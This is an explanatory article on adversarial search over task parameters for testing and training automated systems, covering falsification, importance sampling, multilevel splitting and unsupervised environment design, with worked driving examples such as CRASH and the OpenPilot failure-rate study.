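# Adversarial search over task parameters: falsification, rare-event sampling and unsupervised environment design

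## Task parameters, failure searches and failure rates

Adversarial search over task parameters uses an algorithm to find the settings of a simulator or task generator that an automated system handles badly. Settings can include the speed of another car, the layout of a maze's walls, or the tools available to a software agent. A tester can draw these settings at random, copy them from records of real use, or let an algorithm search for difficult ones. Safety engineers use this search to find failures in cars and aircraft, or to estimate how often such failures occur. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, use the same kind of search to choose training tasks, and benchmark builders use it to make their tests harder.

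Adversarial search over task parameters changes how often hard settings turn up, so it also changes any average computed from the results. A correction can sometimes recover the original average, though testers don't always want that average.

### Parameters, levels and the base distribution

A simulator's *free parameters* are the settings that its designer leaves open. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, call a simulator with free parameters an underspecified environment. Fixing all the free parameters gives one concrete task, called a *level*, such as a single driving scenario or a single maze. The *base distribution* gives the probability of each level under the conditions of interest, such as ordinary traffic.

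For driving, a base distribution can come from measurement. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) studied cut-ins, in which another car changes lane into the space ahead of an automated one. They described each cut-in by the speed of the car cutting in, the gap it leaves, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the rate at which it shrinks. Instrumented cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had recorded 403,581 lane changes, and in roughly 174,000 of them the gap was closing. Zhao and colleagues fitted probability curves to these records and drew simulated cut-ins from the curves. Very small gaps have low probability because drivers rarely leave them. The curves describe drivers in one city, so a tester elsewhere would have to fit new ones.

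In the navigation task of Dennis and colleagues, the free parameters are the positions of the agent, the goal and the obstacles. Nobody has recorded how often each maze occurs in the world, so researchers usually choose these positions uniformly at random, by convention. This choice strongly affects what the mazes look like. Randomly scattered blocks seldom line up into walls, so most random mazes are rooms with scattered obstacles.

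For tasks given to language-model agents, the frequency of different parameter values can sometimes be estimated from data. The free parameters for an agent that handles refund requests might include the customer's wording, the contents of the order database, the set of available tools and whether one of those tools returns an error. A company with logs of past requests could estimate how often each combination occurs, but before launch it can only guess.

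Suppose that one cut-in in 1,000 is tight, and that a car crashes in 20% of tight cut-ins and 0.01% of the others. Its overall crash rate is 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0003. That is about three crashes in 10,000 cut-ins, two of them in tight ones.

### Finding a failure, finding the likeliest one, estimating the rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides safety validation into three problems. *Falsification* is the search for any level on which the system violates its specification, the formal statement of what must not happen. *Most-likely failure analysis* is the search for the failing level that is most probable under the base distribution. *Failure probability estimation* estimates the chance that the system fails on a level drawn from that distribution.

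These jobs need very different numbers of runs. A tester who draws cut-ins at their natural frequency needs about 3,300 runs, on average, to see the invented car's first crash, while a falsifier that tries only tight cut-ins needs about five. In real falsification, the failing parameters aren't known in advance, so the search uses a cost function that scores how close each run came to a violation. For collisions, the score is usually the smallest distance between the vehicles, and an optimiser changes the parameters to reduce it. Corso and colleagues describe a way to adapt this method to find likely failures. Once a run fails, the cost function switches, and the optimiser then tries to raise the probability of the failing run.

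A single failure shows that the system can fail, but not how often. A search that finds no failures does not prove the system safe, since the optimiser may have got stuck in a part of the parameter space where none occur. Proving safety requires formal methods, which cover every possible behaviour. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, describes these methods alongside sampling. Formal methods are hard to scale to large systems, which is the main reason testers of neural-network controllers so often treat the system as a black box and search for failures by running it.

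According to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023), falsifiers also tend to converge on one failure mode instead of exploring the whole distribution of failures. A thousand recorded crashes may therefore be near-copies of one crash, so their count is a poor guide to the failure rate. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the rate first, because a good estimate requires a collection of failures weighted by probability, and that collection already contains individual failures and a candidate for the most likely one. This is right in principle, but an engineer who is still fixing a prototype may want just one crash quickly, and estimating the rate first would slow that down.

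All three jobs assume a fixed agent. Because the car's software doesn't change, its chance of crashing on a given cut-in doesn't change either, so the tester can choose cut-ins in any order and correct for the choice later.

Dennis and colleagues describe a training loop called *unsupervised environment design* (UED), in which one process, the *teacher*, generates levels to suit the current agent, the *student*. The student trains on them, and the teacher then generates more levels for the changed student. The simpler alternative, *domain randomisation*, draws levels at random regardless of how the student is doing. In UED, how often the teacher chooses each kind of level affects what the student learns to expect. A student that trained mostly on tight cut-ins may brake too early in ordinary traffic. This mismatch between the frequencies in training and those in use is called *curriculum-induced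 covariate shift*, and reweighting a test log afterwards cannot remove it.

### Four ways to sum up performance

To compare agents, we have to reduce each agent's results on many levels to one number, and there are several ways to do this. The table applies four of them to the invented car, treating "tight" and "ordinary" as if each were a single level.

| Summary | Question | Invented car |
|---|---|---|
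| Mean over the base distribution | How often will the agent succeed in ordinary use? | 99.97% success |
| Worst case | How badly can it do on any level in range, however rare? | 80% success |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), worst 1% | How well does it do on the hardest 1% of what it will meet? | 98% success |
| Worst-case regret | How far can it fall short of what was achievable? | 20 points, if a perfect driver would avoid every crash |

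*Typical-case performance* is the mean over the base distribution, which for a pass-or-fail task is one minus the failure probability. Worst-case performance does not depend on the base distribution. Zhao and colleagues object to it for that reason, arguing that it exposes a weakness in a controller but gives little information about risk on real roads, and that it may be an unfair way to compare two designs. For example, a car with one terrible but almost impossible failure would rank below a car that is mediocre every day.

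CVaR lies between the mean and the worst case. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) measure it for navigation agents by drawing 10,000 random solvable levels and running the agent ten times on each. They then rerun the agent on only the worst share of levels, say 1%, and report the average success rate of the new runs. The second round is needed because some levels rank among the worst through bad luck. If an agent had a true success rate of exactly 90% on every level, around 130 of the 10,000 levels would still show six successes or fewer out of ten. The worst 1% would appear to have a success rate of about 58%, and new runs on those levels would bring the figure back to about 90%.

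CVaR equals the mean when the share is 100%. At smaller shares it still depends on the distribution of levels, so the worst 1% of uniformly random mazes may not resemble the worst 1% of the buildings in which a robot will work.

*Regret* on a level is the highest return (total reward) that any agent could get there minus the return that this agent gets. It distinguishes levels where this agent could do better from levels where no agent could do well. The invented car crashes in 20% of the tight cut-ins, so its regret there is 20 points if a perfect driver would never crash, but only 5 if even a perfect driver would crash in 15% of them.

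Dennis and colleagues use small payoff tables to show how the choice of summary can mislead a designer. In one table, policy A earns 0 on both levels, while policy B earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second. A designer who maximises the worst case picks A to avoid losing 1 point. Minimising the maximum regret would favour B, which falls at most 1 short of the better policy, while A falls up to 100 short. In another table, one policy earns 75 on every level and always succeeds, while five others average 80 under uniform draws but don't guarantee success. A designer who maximises the mean picks one of those five. Dennis and colleagues built PAIRED, a training method in which a teacher looks for levels of high regret. These examples don't show that regret is the right summary for a regulator, who will usually want to know how many people get hurt, which depends on the base distribution.

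### What plain random testing costs

The direct way to estimate a failure probability p is to draw N levels from the base distribution, run the system on each and count. Every run is a biased coin flip with variance p(1 − p), so the observed failure rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p turns this into a relative error e, and solving for N gives

N ≈ (1 − p) / (p e²).

For p = 0.0001 and e = 0.1, that is about one million runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives this as a rule of thumb: estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. The error here is one standard deviation, so roughly a third of such estimates would still be off by more than 10%. Zhao and colleagues include a factor for the confidence level, which multiplies the number of runs by 3.8 at 95% confidence.

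Showing that a failure rate is below some bound takes fewer runs than estimating the rate. A system with a failure rate of 0.0001 would get through 30,000 random runs without a failure only about 5% of the time, so a failure-free record of that length is fair evidence that the rate is lower, but it doesn't show how much lower.

These numbers are impractical to reach on real roads. Zhao and colleagues calculate from 2013 US figures that there was one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles and one fatal crash per 99 million miles. Miles are easier to run in simulation, but crashes remain just as rare, and a detailed simulator can be slow. Researchers therefore want to sample dangerous levels more often than they naturally occur.

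### Sampling the dangerous levels and correcting for it

Write b(θ) for the base probability of a level θ, and F(θ) for the chance that the system fails on it. The failure probability is the sum over all levels

p = Σ b(θ) F(θ).

Now let a search draw its levels from some other distribution q(θ), the *proposal distribution*. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(θ) changes nothing:

p = Σ q(θ) · [b(θ)/q(θ)] · F(θ).

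The right-hand side is an average over levels drawn from q, in which each failure counts b(θ)/q(θ), the *importance weight*, instead of 1. A tester therefore draws N levels from q, adds up the weights of the levels where the system failed, and divides by N. The expected value of the result is p. The same argument holds for continuous parameters, with integrals in place of sums.

Dividing by q(θ) is valid only where q(θ) is above zero. Corso and colleagues state that the proposal must give positive probability to every level that has positive base probability and on which the system can fail. The proposal can safely leave out levels on which the system never fails.

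Suppose a search has discovered that tight cut-ins are dangerous for the invented car, and draws them 90% of the time.

| | Tight cut-ins | Ordinary cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Crash rate | 20% | 0.01% |
| Proposal probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Importance weight | 0.0011 | 9.99 |
| Share of all runs that crash | 0.18 | 0.00001 |
| The same share after weighting | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

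The car crashes in 18% of the runs, about 600 times its true crash rate. The 18% figure accurately describes the search but is not an estimate of how often the car crashes. With the weights applied, the two columns add up to the true rate of 0.0003.

If the search never draws ordinary cut-ins, every weight is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002. That is a third too low, and more runs will not correct it. The mistake is hard to notice because, with a crash in every fifth run, the apparent relative error falls to 10% after only 400 runs.

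*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a worse version of this, in which the proposal does satisfy the condition. In its example, the single parameter follows a standard bell curve, and the system fails far out on either side, say above +3 or below −3. The proposal is the same curve shifted to centre on the right-hand threshold. It is positive everywhere, so the estimate is unbiased in theory, but it produces a value below −3 only about once in a billion draws. In practice the tester gets half the true rate. The paper shows that the error computed from the sample itself will, with high probability, not reveal the problem. A proposal has to reach every failure region within the available number of runs, which is a much harder condition to meet than being positive there.

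Search algorithms that learn the proposal distribution as they go can easily miss a failure region. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that, in a two-parameter test problem with three separate failure regions, an adaptive method with light-tailed proposals missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. Heavier tails, which send more draws far from the failures already found, made the method more likely to find the third region but cannot guarantee that it will.

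A proposal that covers every kind of failure can still give a poor estimate of the failure rate. For the invented car, the 90% proposal gives a crash in an ordinary cut-in a weight of almost 10, about 9,000 times the weight of a crash in a tight one. In a batch of 1,000 runs, the tester will most likely record no ordinary crash and report a rate of 0.0002. About one batch in a hundred includes an ordinary crash, which raises the estimate to 0.01, more than thirty times the true rate. The average over many batches is correct, but that doesn't help a tester who has only one. Although the 90% proposal is excellent at producing crashes, the variance formula that Corso and colleagues give implies that it needs about 1.1 million runs to estimate their rate with a relative error of 10%. Plain random testing of the same car needs 330,000.

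By the same formula, the best split between tight and ordinary cut-ins draws tight ones only about 4% of the time and needs about 120,000 runs. The gain is modest because a third of the car's crashes are spread thinly over ordinary traffic, and changing the split can't focus the runs on those crashes.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit the weights with a *defensive mixture*. A fraction α of the draws comes from the failure-seeking distribution and the rest from the base distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 1/2, the maximum weight is 2 and the invented car needs about 220,000 runs. They tested the method on a simulated car that must brake behind another. They took starting conditions that are safe if the car can brake at 8 m/s², weakened the brakes to 3 m/s², and estimated what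 fraction of those starts now end in a collision. The gap between their upper bound and the true rate shrank roughly as 1/N, compared with 1/√N for random testing. The setting suited the method because it had few parameters and a failure region that they could enclose in a single flat-sided shape.

A perfect proposal would draw only failing levels, each in proportion to its base probability. Every run would then fail and carry the same weight, p, so one run would be enough to determine p. But to build this proposal, the tester would already have to know p and every failure. Practical methods approach it in steps, either by refitting the proposal to the failures found so far (the cross-entropy method) or by working through a series of increasingly severe near-failures (adaptive multilevel splitting).

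Zhao and colleagues used the cross-entropy method on their cut-ins and reported that it sped up evaluation by a factor of 2,000 to 20,000, measured in miles driven. For conflicts, in which the automated car comes within a set distance of the one cutting in, the factor was about 2,800. Much of that comes from simulating only the seconds around a lane change instead of the uneventful miles in between. The weighted search needed 364 simulated cut-ins, while random sampling needed 5,900, about sixteen times as many.

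## Falsifying driving planners with adversarial traffic

Falsification needs no base distribution, so researchers who test driving software can let the search control the other cars. In *CRASH*, Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024) trained one adversarial car to hit a tested car on a simulated two-lane highway. They then retrained the tested car's planner, the software that chooses its speed and lane, against the adversaries that had beaten it.

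Each run started with the adversary in one of eight positions around the tested car, chosen uniformly at random. The free parameters were this position and every manoeuvre the adversary made afterwards. Kulkarni and colleagues tested two planners. One followed two standard fixed rules, the Intelligent Driver Model for keeping a distance from the car ahead and MOBIL for changing lanes. The other was a neural network trained to drive by reinforcement learning.

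The adversary was a neural network too. It estimated the future reward of each available manoeuvre and picked the one with the highest estimate. At first it earned a reward only for a crash. When it always started behind and to the left of the tested car, it soon learned to speed up and ram the car from the rear. With all eight starting positions it learned much more slowly, because it had too few crashes to learn from. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards, based on time to collision, for closing in on the tested car, and penalties for moving away. Averaged over ten training runs, the resulting adversaries hit the rule-based planner 97% of the time and the learned planner 90% of the time.

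These rates include every collision, whoever caused it. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge this and leave to future work the search for crashes that are clearly the tested car's fault.

### Retraining the planner on its crashes

The retraining, which they call safety hardening, ran for five cycles. In each cycle, they trained a new adversary against a frozen planner, then froze the adversary and trained the planner to avoid it. They compared three ways of choosing the planner's opponents: using only the newest adversary, drawing uniformly from all earlier ones, or favouring those with a high Elo rating, the skill score used in chess.

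| Opponents in training | Mean crash rate before | After five cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 60% | 52% |
| Uniform draw | 64% | 38% |
| Favouring high Elo | 56% | 58% |

The "26%" reduction in the paper's abstract is a fall of 26 percentage points, from 64% to 38%, or about 41% of the original rate. It applies only to the uniform draw. Most of the reduction came in the first cycle, which brought the rate down to 43%, and the last three cycles made no clear difference. A planner trained only against the newest adversary forgot the older ones. After five cycles, it crashed in 20% of runs against the latest adversary and in about 60% against each of the other four.

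The 38% figure probably makes the planner look better than it is, because by the fifth cycle the planner had trained against all five adversaries in the test. Kulkarni and colleagues also measured hardening only against adversaries, so their figures can't show whether the planner got worse at driving among ordinary cars. The more recent *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) gives the adversarial role to a few selected cars and uses a normal driving model for the rest of the traffic.

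### The search loop and its optimisers

Nearly all falsifiers for driving run the same loop. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique*, describe a simple version for a pedestrian who crosses in front of a car. An optimiser proposes values for parameters such as the car's speed, its distance from the pedestrian and the pedestrian's walking speed, each within a fixed range. A simulator runs the encounter. A score measures how dangerous it was, using the distance between the car and the pedestrian, a formal safe-distance rule and whether they collided. The optimiser uses this score to shift its next proposals towards more dangerous values.

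Many falsifiers use a score called *robustness*, which is positive when the system meets its specification and negative when the system violates it. If the specification is to stay at least 2 metres from every other vehicle, robustness is the smallest distance during the run minus 2. A run with a closest approach of 5 metres scores 3, and a collision scores −2. CRASH used its time-to-collision rewards instead.

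| Optimiser | How it chooses the next run | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then tries settings that look dangerous or uncertain | Few parameters and a slow simulator |
| Evolutionary search | Keeps the most dangerous settings, then mixes and mutates them | Many parameters and cheap runs |
| Cross-entropy method | Draws a batch from a distribution, then refits it to the most dangerous part of the batch | Settings that a simple distribution can describe |
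| Reinforcement learning | Trains a policy that reacts to the tested car at every time step | Long sequences of manoeuvres |

*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) directly compared reinforcement learning with the cross-entropy method. The attacker drives in front of several other cars and must make two of them come too close to each other. It must keep a safe distance itself, so it cannot ram them. The tested cars used adaptive cruise control and the MOBIL lane-change model. The reinforcement learning attacker learned to control its own throttle and steering, while the cross-entropy method tuned the parameters of a ready-made manoeuvre.

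In a single lane, the cross-entropy method found about 528 failures in 1,000 runs and reinforcement learning found 104. On a multi-lane highway, reinforcement learning found 155 and the cross-entropy method found 118. But each reinforcement learning run on the highway took 7.2 seconds, compared with 2.2 for the cross-entropy method, which therefore still found about 2.5 times as many failures per hour of simulation. Chang and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning finds more realistic failures, because its attacker drove more like a non-adversarial driver. The evidence for this is weak, because in both settings that difference is smaller than the standard deviation across their four repetitions.

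Language models can also run the search. In *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026), a small language model wrote manoeuvres for two cars in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and a more capable model gave advice whenever progress stalled. About 91% of the scenarios ended in a crash, compared with 79% for PAFOT, a genetic algorithm. PAFOT still found more crashes per simulated hour (179 against 136), apparently because some of its runs settled on near-instant collisions. The advice did not visibly raise the crash rate, which was 90% for scenarios with it and 93% for those without it. However, these two rates are not directly comparable, because the advice came only when the search was already doing badly.

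### Crashes that no planner could avoid

Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018) argue in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* that the specification "do not crash!" "can be trivially falsified". In their example, a very slow car cuts in just ahead of a fast one. Suppose the tested car is doing 25 m/s and a car doing 5 m/s pulls in 10 metres ahead. If the tested car brakes at 8 m/s², it closes 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres on the slower car before their speeds match, so unless it has room to swerve, it will crash whatever its software does. A falsifier that can choose the gap will soon find this case, but the engineer learns nothing about the planner from it.

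**Restricting blame.** One reply is to count only crashes for which the tested car is responsible. A common standard is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules. Its safe gap between a rear car at speed v and a front car at speed w is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it must then apply, and B is the hardest braking the front car can manage. The rear car is to blame if the gap falls below d and it does not respond as the rules require.

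*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) added RSS to a search over pedestrian movements and sensor noise at a crosswalk. The search counted a collision as a failure only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a set fraction of the run. Without this rule, the car was not at fault in the most common crashes. Every crash found with the rule involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car behaved improperly for over a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

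So the rule changes what a search finds, but who is to blame depends on its constants. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car reacted instantly. At 20 m/s, a response time of one second would add at least 20 metres to the safe gap.

Another way to assign blame is to replay the crash with a better driver. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, keep the adversary's path fixed and replace the tested car's braking with that of a "careful and competent" driver, a standard from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. If the model driver avoids the crash, the tested car is judged at fault. It was at fault in 7.3% of the crashes from STRIVE, an earlier scenario generator, 44.8% of those from another generator, SafeSim, and 88.7% of those from their own generator,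 CARS.

Whether a crash counts as the tested car's fault depends on the model driver. The CARS figure was 79.7% and 97.1% with two alternative models. In 73.8% of the crashes, the tested car was at fault under all three models. The main figure fell to 57.5% at German roundabouts. The model driver can brake but not steer away, so this method treats a crash that a swerve would have prevented as unavoidable.

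Ghazal and colleagues used a rougher check, calling a crash avoidable if, at some point in the last two seconds before impact, the tested car had either 5 metres of free space to one side or enough room ahead to stop. By this measure, 40% of their crashes were avoidable at a target speed of 60 mph and 80% at 48 mph. The stopping distance in their formula falls from about 57 to 37 metres between those speeds, which probably explains much of the change. The crash rate was about 91% at both speeds, so it did not reflect the doubling in the share of avoidable crashes.

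Testers can also report at-fault collisions separately from those where the planner was not at fault. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) does this for a simple planner that holds a constant speed. Adversarial scenes raised the planner's at-fault collisions from 8% to 17% of scenes, while its other collisions fell from 10% to 6%.

**Testing where some controller can succeed.** Chou and colleagues prefer a proof that the failure was avoidable. They compute a *controlled invariant set*, a set of states from which some controller can keep the car safe forever, whatever the car ahead does within given limits. To compute it, they treat driving as a game between the controller and the car ahead. They then start tests on the edge of this set, where staying safe is possible but hard.

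Chou and colleagues also ran S-TaLiRo, a standard falsification tool, on the cruise control in Comma AI's open-source driving package. It found a violation of following-distance rules in 68% of its attempts, but only 51% of attempts produced a violation that started inside the set. For a quarter of the violations, there was therefore no proof that any controller could have done better. In their own tests, the cruise control often followed too closely but never crashed.

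The proof holds only under the limits it assumes. Chou and colleagues assumed that the car ahead brakes very gently, at no more than 0.97 m/s². Allowing that car to brake in an emergency would shrink the set. They also limited the tested car to comfortable braking, about 2.9 m/s², so a car that starts outside the set might still avoid a crash by braking hard. The method needs equations for the car's motion and becomes difficult with many vehicles, so it suits cruise control and lane keeping better than a busy junction.

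A less demanding option is to compare two existing systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a differential search for failures that occur in one system but not in another. If the second system doesn't fail in the same scenario, the failure was avoidable, but the search will miss any weakness that both systems share. Regret filters out unsolvable levels in a similar way.

**Seeking the most likely failure.** Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and others first applied to aircraft collision avoidance, is a method for most-likely failure analysis. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as choosing disturbances a₀, …, aₜ to

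maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E,

where s is the state of the simulation and E is the set of failures. A model of the environment supplies the probabilities.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for collisions between pedestrians and a car approaching a crosswalk. At each time step, the search chooses a disturbance, made up of each pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. It receives a penalty of log(1 + M), where M is the disturbance's distance from the average one, in standard deviations. A run that ends without a collision receives a further penalty of 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The search therefore scores best when it finds a collision that needs only small disturbances.

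This penalty is only a rough proxy for probability. Ten disturbances of one standard deviation receive a total penalty of 6.9, while a single disturbance of ten standard deviations receives 2.4. Under the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues assume, the single large disturbance is far less likely than the ten small ones, so the reward can rank a less likely failure above a more likely one.

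A probable failure may also be unavoidable. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian in two of their three scenarios. The third exposed a flaw in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. Corso and colleagues ran a test with two cars and two pedestrians. Plain adaptive stress testing found 25 failures, all in which a pedestrian had moved too close to a stopped car. When they added a reward for failures unlike the earlier ones, ten of the 25 were of other kinds. In four of those, a car failed to brake for a pedestrian, and in the other six, one car got too close to the other.

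The pedestrian model explains much of this. On average, its pedestrians hold their course and ignore the car, so walking into a stopped car counts as fairly normal. A realistic traffic model would rank the slow car that cuts in 10 metres ahead below more ordinary failures. It would not remove unavoidable crashes that are also common, so adaptive stress testing still needs a blame rule or a reference controller.

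### From crash rates to crashes per mile

In Ghazal and colleagues' 60 mph tests, the search produced about 128 crashes per simulated hour. That is at least one every half mile, roughly a million times the rate of police-reported crashes on US roads. The search chose the manoeuvres of the two other cars on the road to make the tested car crash, so this rate is not evidence that the tested car was a million times worse than a human driver.

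In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) show how much the same car's crash rate depends on how the other drivers' disturbances are sampled. Their car turned left across a road with four other vehicles. It crashed in 0.11% of runs when the disturbances followed an assumed probability model, in 3.3% when every disturbance was equally likely, and in 22% when a failure-seeking policy chose them. They lacked driving data and picked the model's probabilities by hand, so even the 0.11% is not an estimate of the crash rate on real roads.

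For the rule-based planner in CRASH, the link between the two kinds of rate would be

crashes per mile = 0.97 × (encounters per mile with a driver like the adversary) + (all other crashes per mile).

Kulkarni and colleagues measured only the 0.97. If a car meets such a driver once in a thousand miles, the first term is about one crash per thousand miles. If it meets one once in a billion miles, the term is a million times smaller, but the collision rate in the simulator is still 97%. Importance weights cannot convert that 97% into a crash rate for ordinary traffic, because CRASH has no base probabilities for the adversary's manoeuvres. The trained adversary also makes only one choice in each situation, so it never tries other ways to make the planner crash. Researchers who tested the driver-assistance software OpenPilot had a model of ordinary traffic, so they could estimate a rate.

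Collision rates are a poor guide even to which planner is safer, because they depend on the adversary. The 97% and 90% rates come from different adversaries, each trained against a different planner. In the hardening experiment that used only the newest adversary, the original planner crashed in 86% of runs against the first adversary and 28% against the fourth.

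## Estimating how often OpenPilot fails in simulated highway traffic

OpenPilot is open-source driver-assistance software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car on the highway while a human driver supervises. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) estimated how often the then-current version would crash, or nearly crash, in ordinary simulated traffic. By then, more than 4,500 cars with OpenPilot had driven over 10 million miles in total, but no rigorous public statistics on its safety existed.

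The figures are for seven-year-old software, but the method is still current. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test automated driving, reports that practitioners use similar techniques but find them hard to apply to scenarios with many parameters.

### The traffic model and the danger score

Each run put OpenPilot's car and five others on a one-kilometre stretch of highway in the CARLA simulator for up to ten seconds. A level had 426 free parameters.

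| Free parameters | Number | Base distribution | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4 | Height of the sun, cloud, rain and water on the road, each over a fixed range | Assumed |
| Starting positions and speeds of six cars | 18 | 200 to 700 metres along the road, within 25 cm of the lane centre, at 15 to 25 m/s, with middle values likeliest | Assumed |
| Behaviour of the other drivers | 404 | A bell curve over the weights of a neural network | Learned from recorded traffic |

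The driver model came from *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by much the same group. The group trained several neural networks to imitate the human drivers in NGSim, a set of highway recordings from the US Department of Transportation, and fitted a normal distribution to the weights in the networks' last layers. Each draw from the distribution gives a slightly different driver. In the OpenPilot study, a single draw controlled all five cars in a run, so the traffic never included one reckless driver among four careful ones.

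The weather, however, was not based on data. The formulas make it rain in about 42% of runs, far more often than on most roads. They also put the sun directly overhead as often as on the horizon, and never make it night.

A run's score was its smallest time to collision with any other car, measured between the cars' outlines. Norden and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the score fell below 0.1 seconds, so some failures were very near misses rather than collisions. A car two metres behind another and closing at 20 m/s is exactly at that limit.

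How the score is calculated affects which crashes a search finds. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the tested car. A car's sides are closer to its centre than its bumpers are, so sideswipes got the most dangerous scores and the search found many of them.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

At a failure rate of one in 10,000, random testing needs about a million runs to get the relative error down to 10%. *Adaptive multilevel splitting*, which engineers also call subset simulation, reaches the failures through a series of less dangerous thresholds. If f is a run's score and L₁ > L₂ > … are the thresholds, then

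P(f < 0.1) = P(f < L₁) × P(f < L₂ | f < L₁) × … × P(f < 0.1 | f < the last threshold before it).

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest number of runs. The algorithm picks the thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw N levels from the base distribution, simulate them and sort the runs by score.
2. Discard a fixed share of the runs, starting with the safest. The lowest score among the discarded runs becomes the new threshold. Record the share of all runs that scored below it.
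3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.
4. Perturb each copy by changing its parameters slightly and simulating it again. Reject the change if the new score is above the threshold. If the new parameters are less probable under the base distribution, reject the change some of the time even when the score is low enough.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches 0.1 seconds, then multiply the recorded shares.

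The partial rejection in step 4 is a standard technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It keeps the surviving runs in proportion to their base probabilities, so the final product is a probability for ordinary traffic. A falsifier has no such step, so it moves towards whatever scores worst.

Here is an invented example with ten runs, which discards the safest half each time.

| Round | Scores in seconds, safest first | Threshold | Share below it | Product so far |
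|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1, 7.4, 6.0, 5.2, 4.8, 4.1, 3.3, 2.9, 2.2, 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.4, 4.1, 3.7, 3.3, 2.9, 2.6, 2.2, 1.9, 1.6, 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.7, 2.6, 2.2, 2.0, 1.9, 1.6, 1.4, 1.1, 0.8, 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1.7, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.07 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.09, 0.07, 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
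| 6 | 0.35, 0.3, 0.2, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.022 |

In round 6, the fifth-safest run scores 0.08, which is a failure, so the threshold stops at 0.1. Seven of the ten runs score below 0.1, so the estimated failure rate is 0.5⁵ × 0.7, or about 2.2%. With one perturbation per copy, this takes 35 simulations. Ten runs per round are far too few for a reliable estimate, and Norden and colleagues started with 450.

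The number of rounds grows slowly as failures get rarer. *SCARCE* (2026) describes the usual design, which keeps a tenth of the runs in each round. Estimating a failure rate of one in 10,000 then takes about four rounds, and estimating a rate of one in a million takes about six. Random testing would need 100 times as many runs for the second rate as for the first.

### A sampler trained on the failures

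Splitting produces an estimate and a collection of failures, but no quick way to generate more of them. Norden and colleagues therefore trained a *normalizing flow* on the failures, a neural network that turns draws from a standard bell curve into new levels through a series of reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the exact probability density of each generated level can be calculated, and from that its importance weight. Unlike a predictor trained on weaker versions of the same agent, the flow can only generate levels similar to the failures that splitting has already found.

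At the 0.1-second threshold, the flow generated about 1,000 times as many failures as random testing. Its estimates had about 100 times less variance than random testing's at all thresholds up to one second, so random testing would have needed roughly 100 times as many runs to be as precise. In this comparison, random testing got extra runs to match those that splitting had used. Splitting without the flow reduced the variance by a factor of ten at most.

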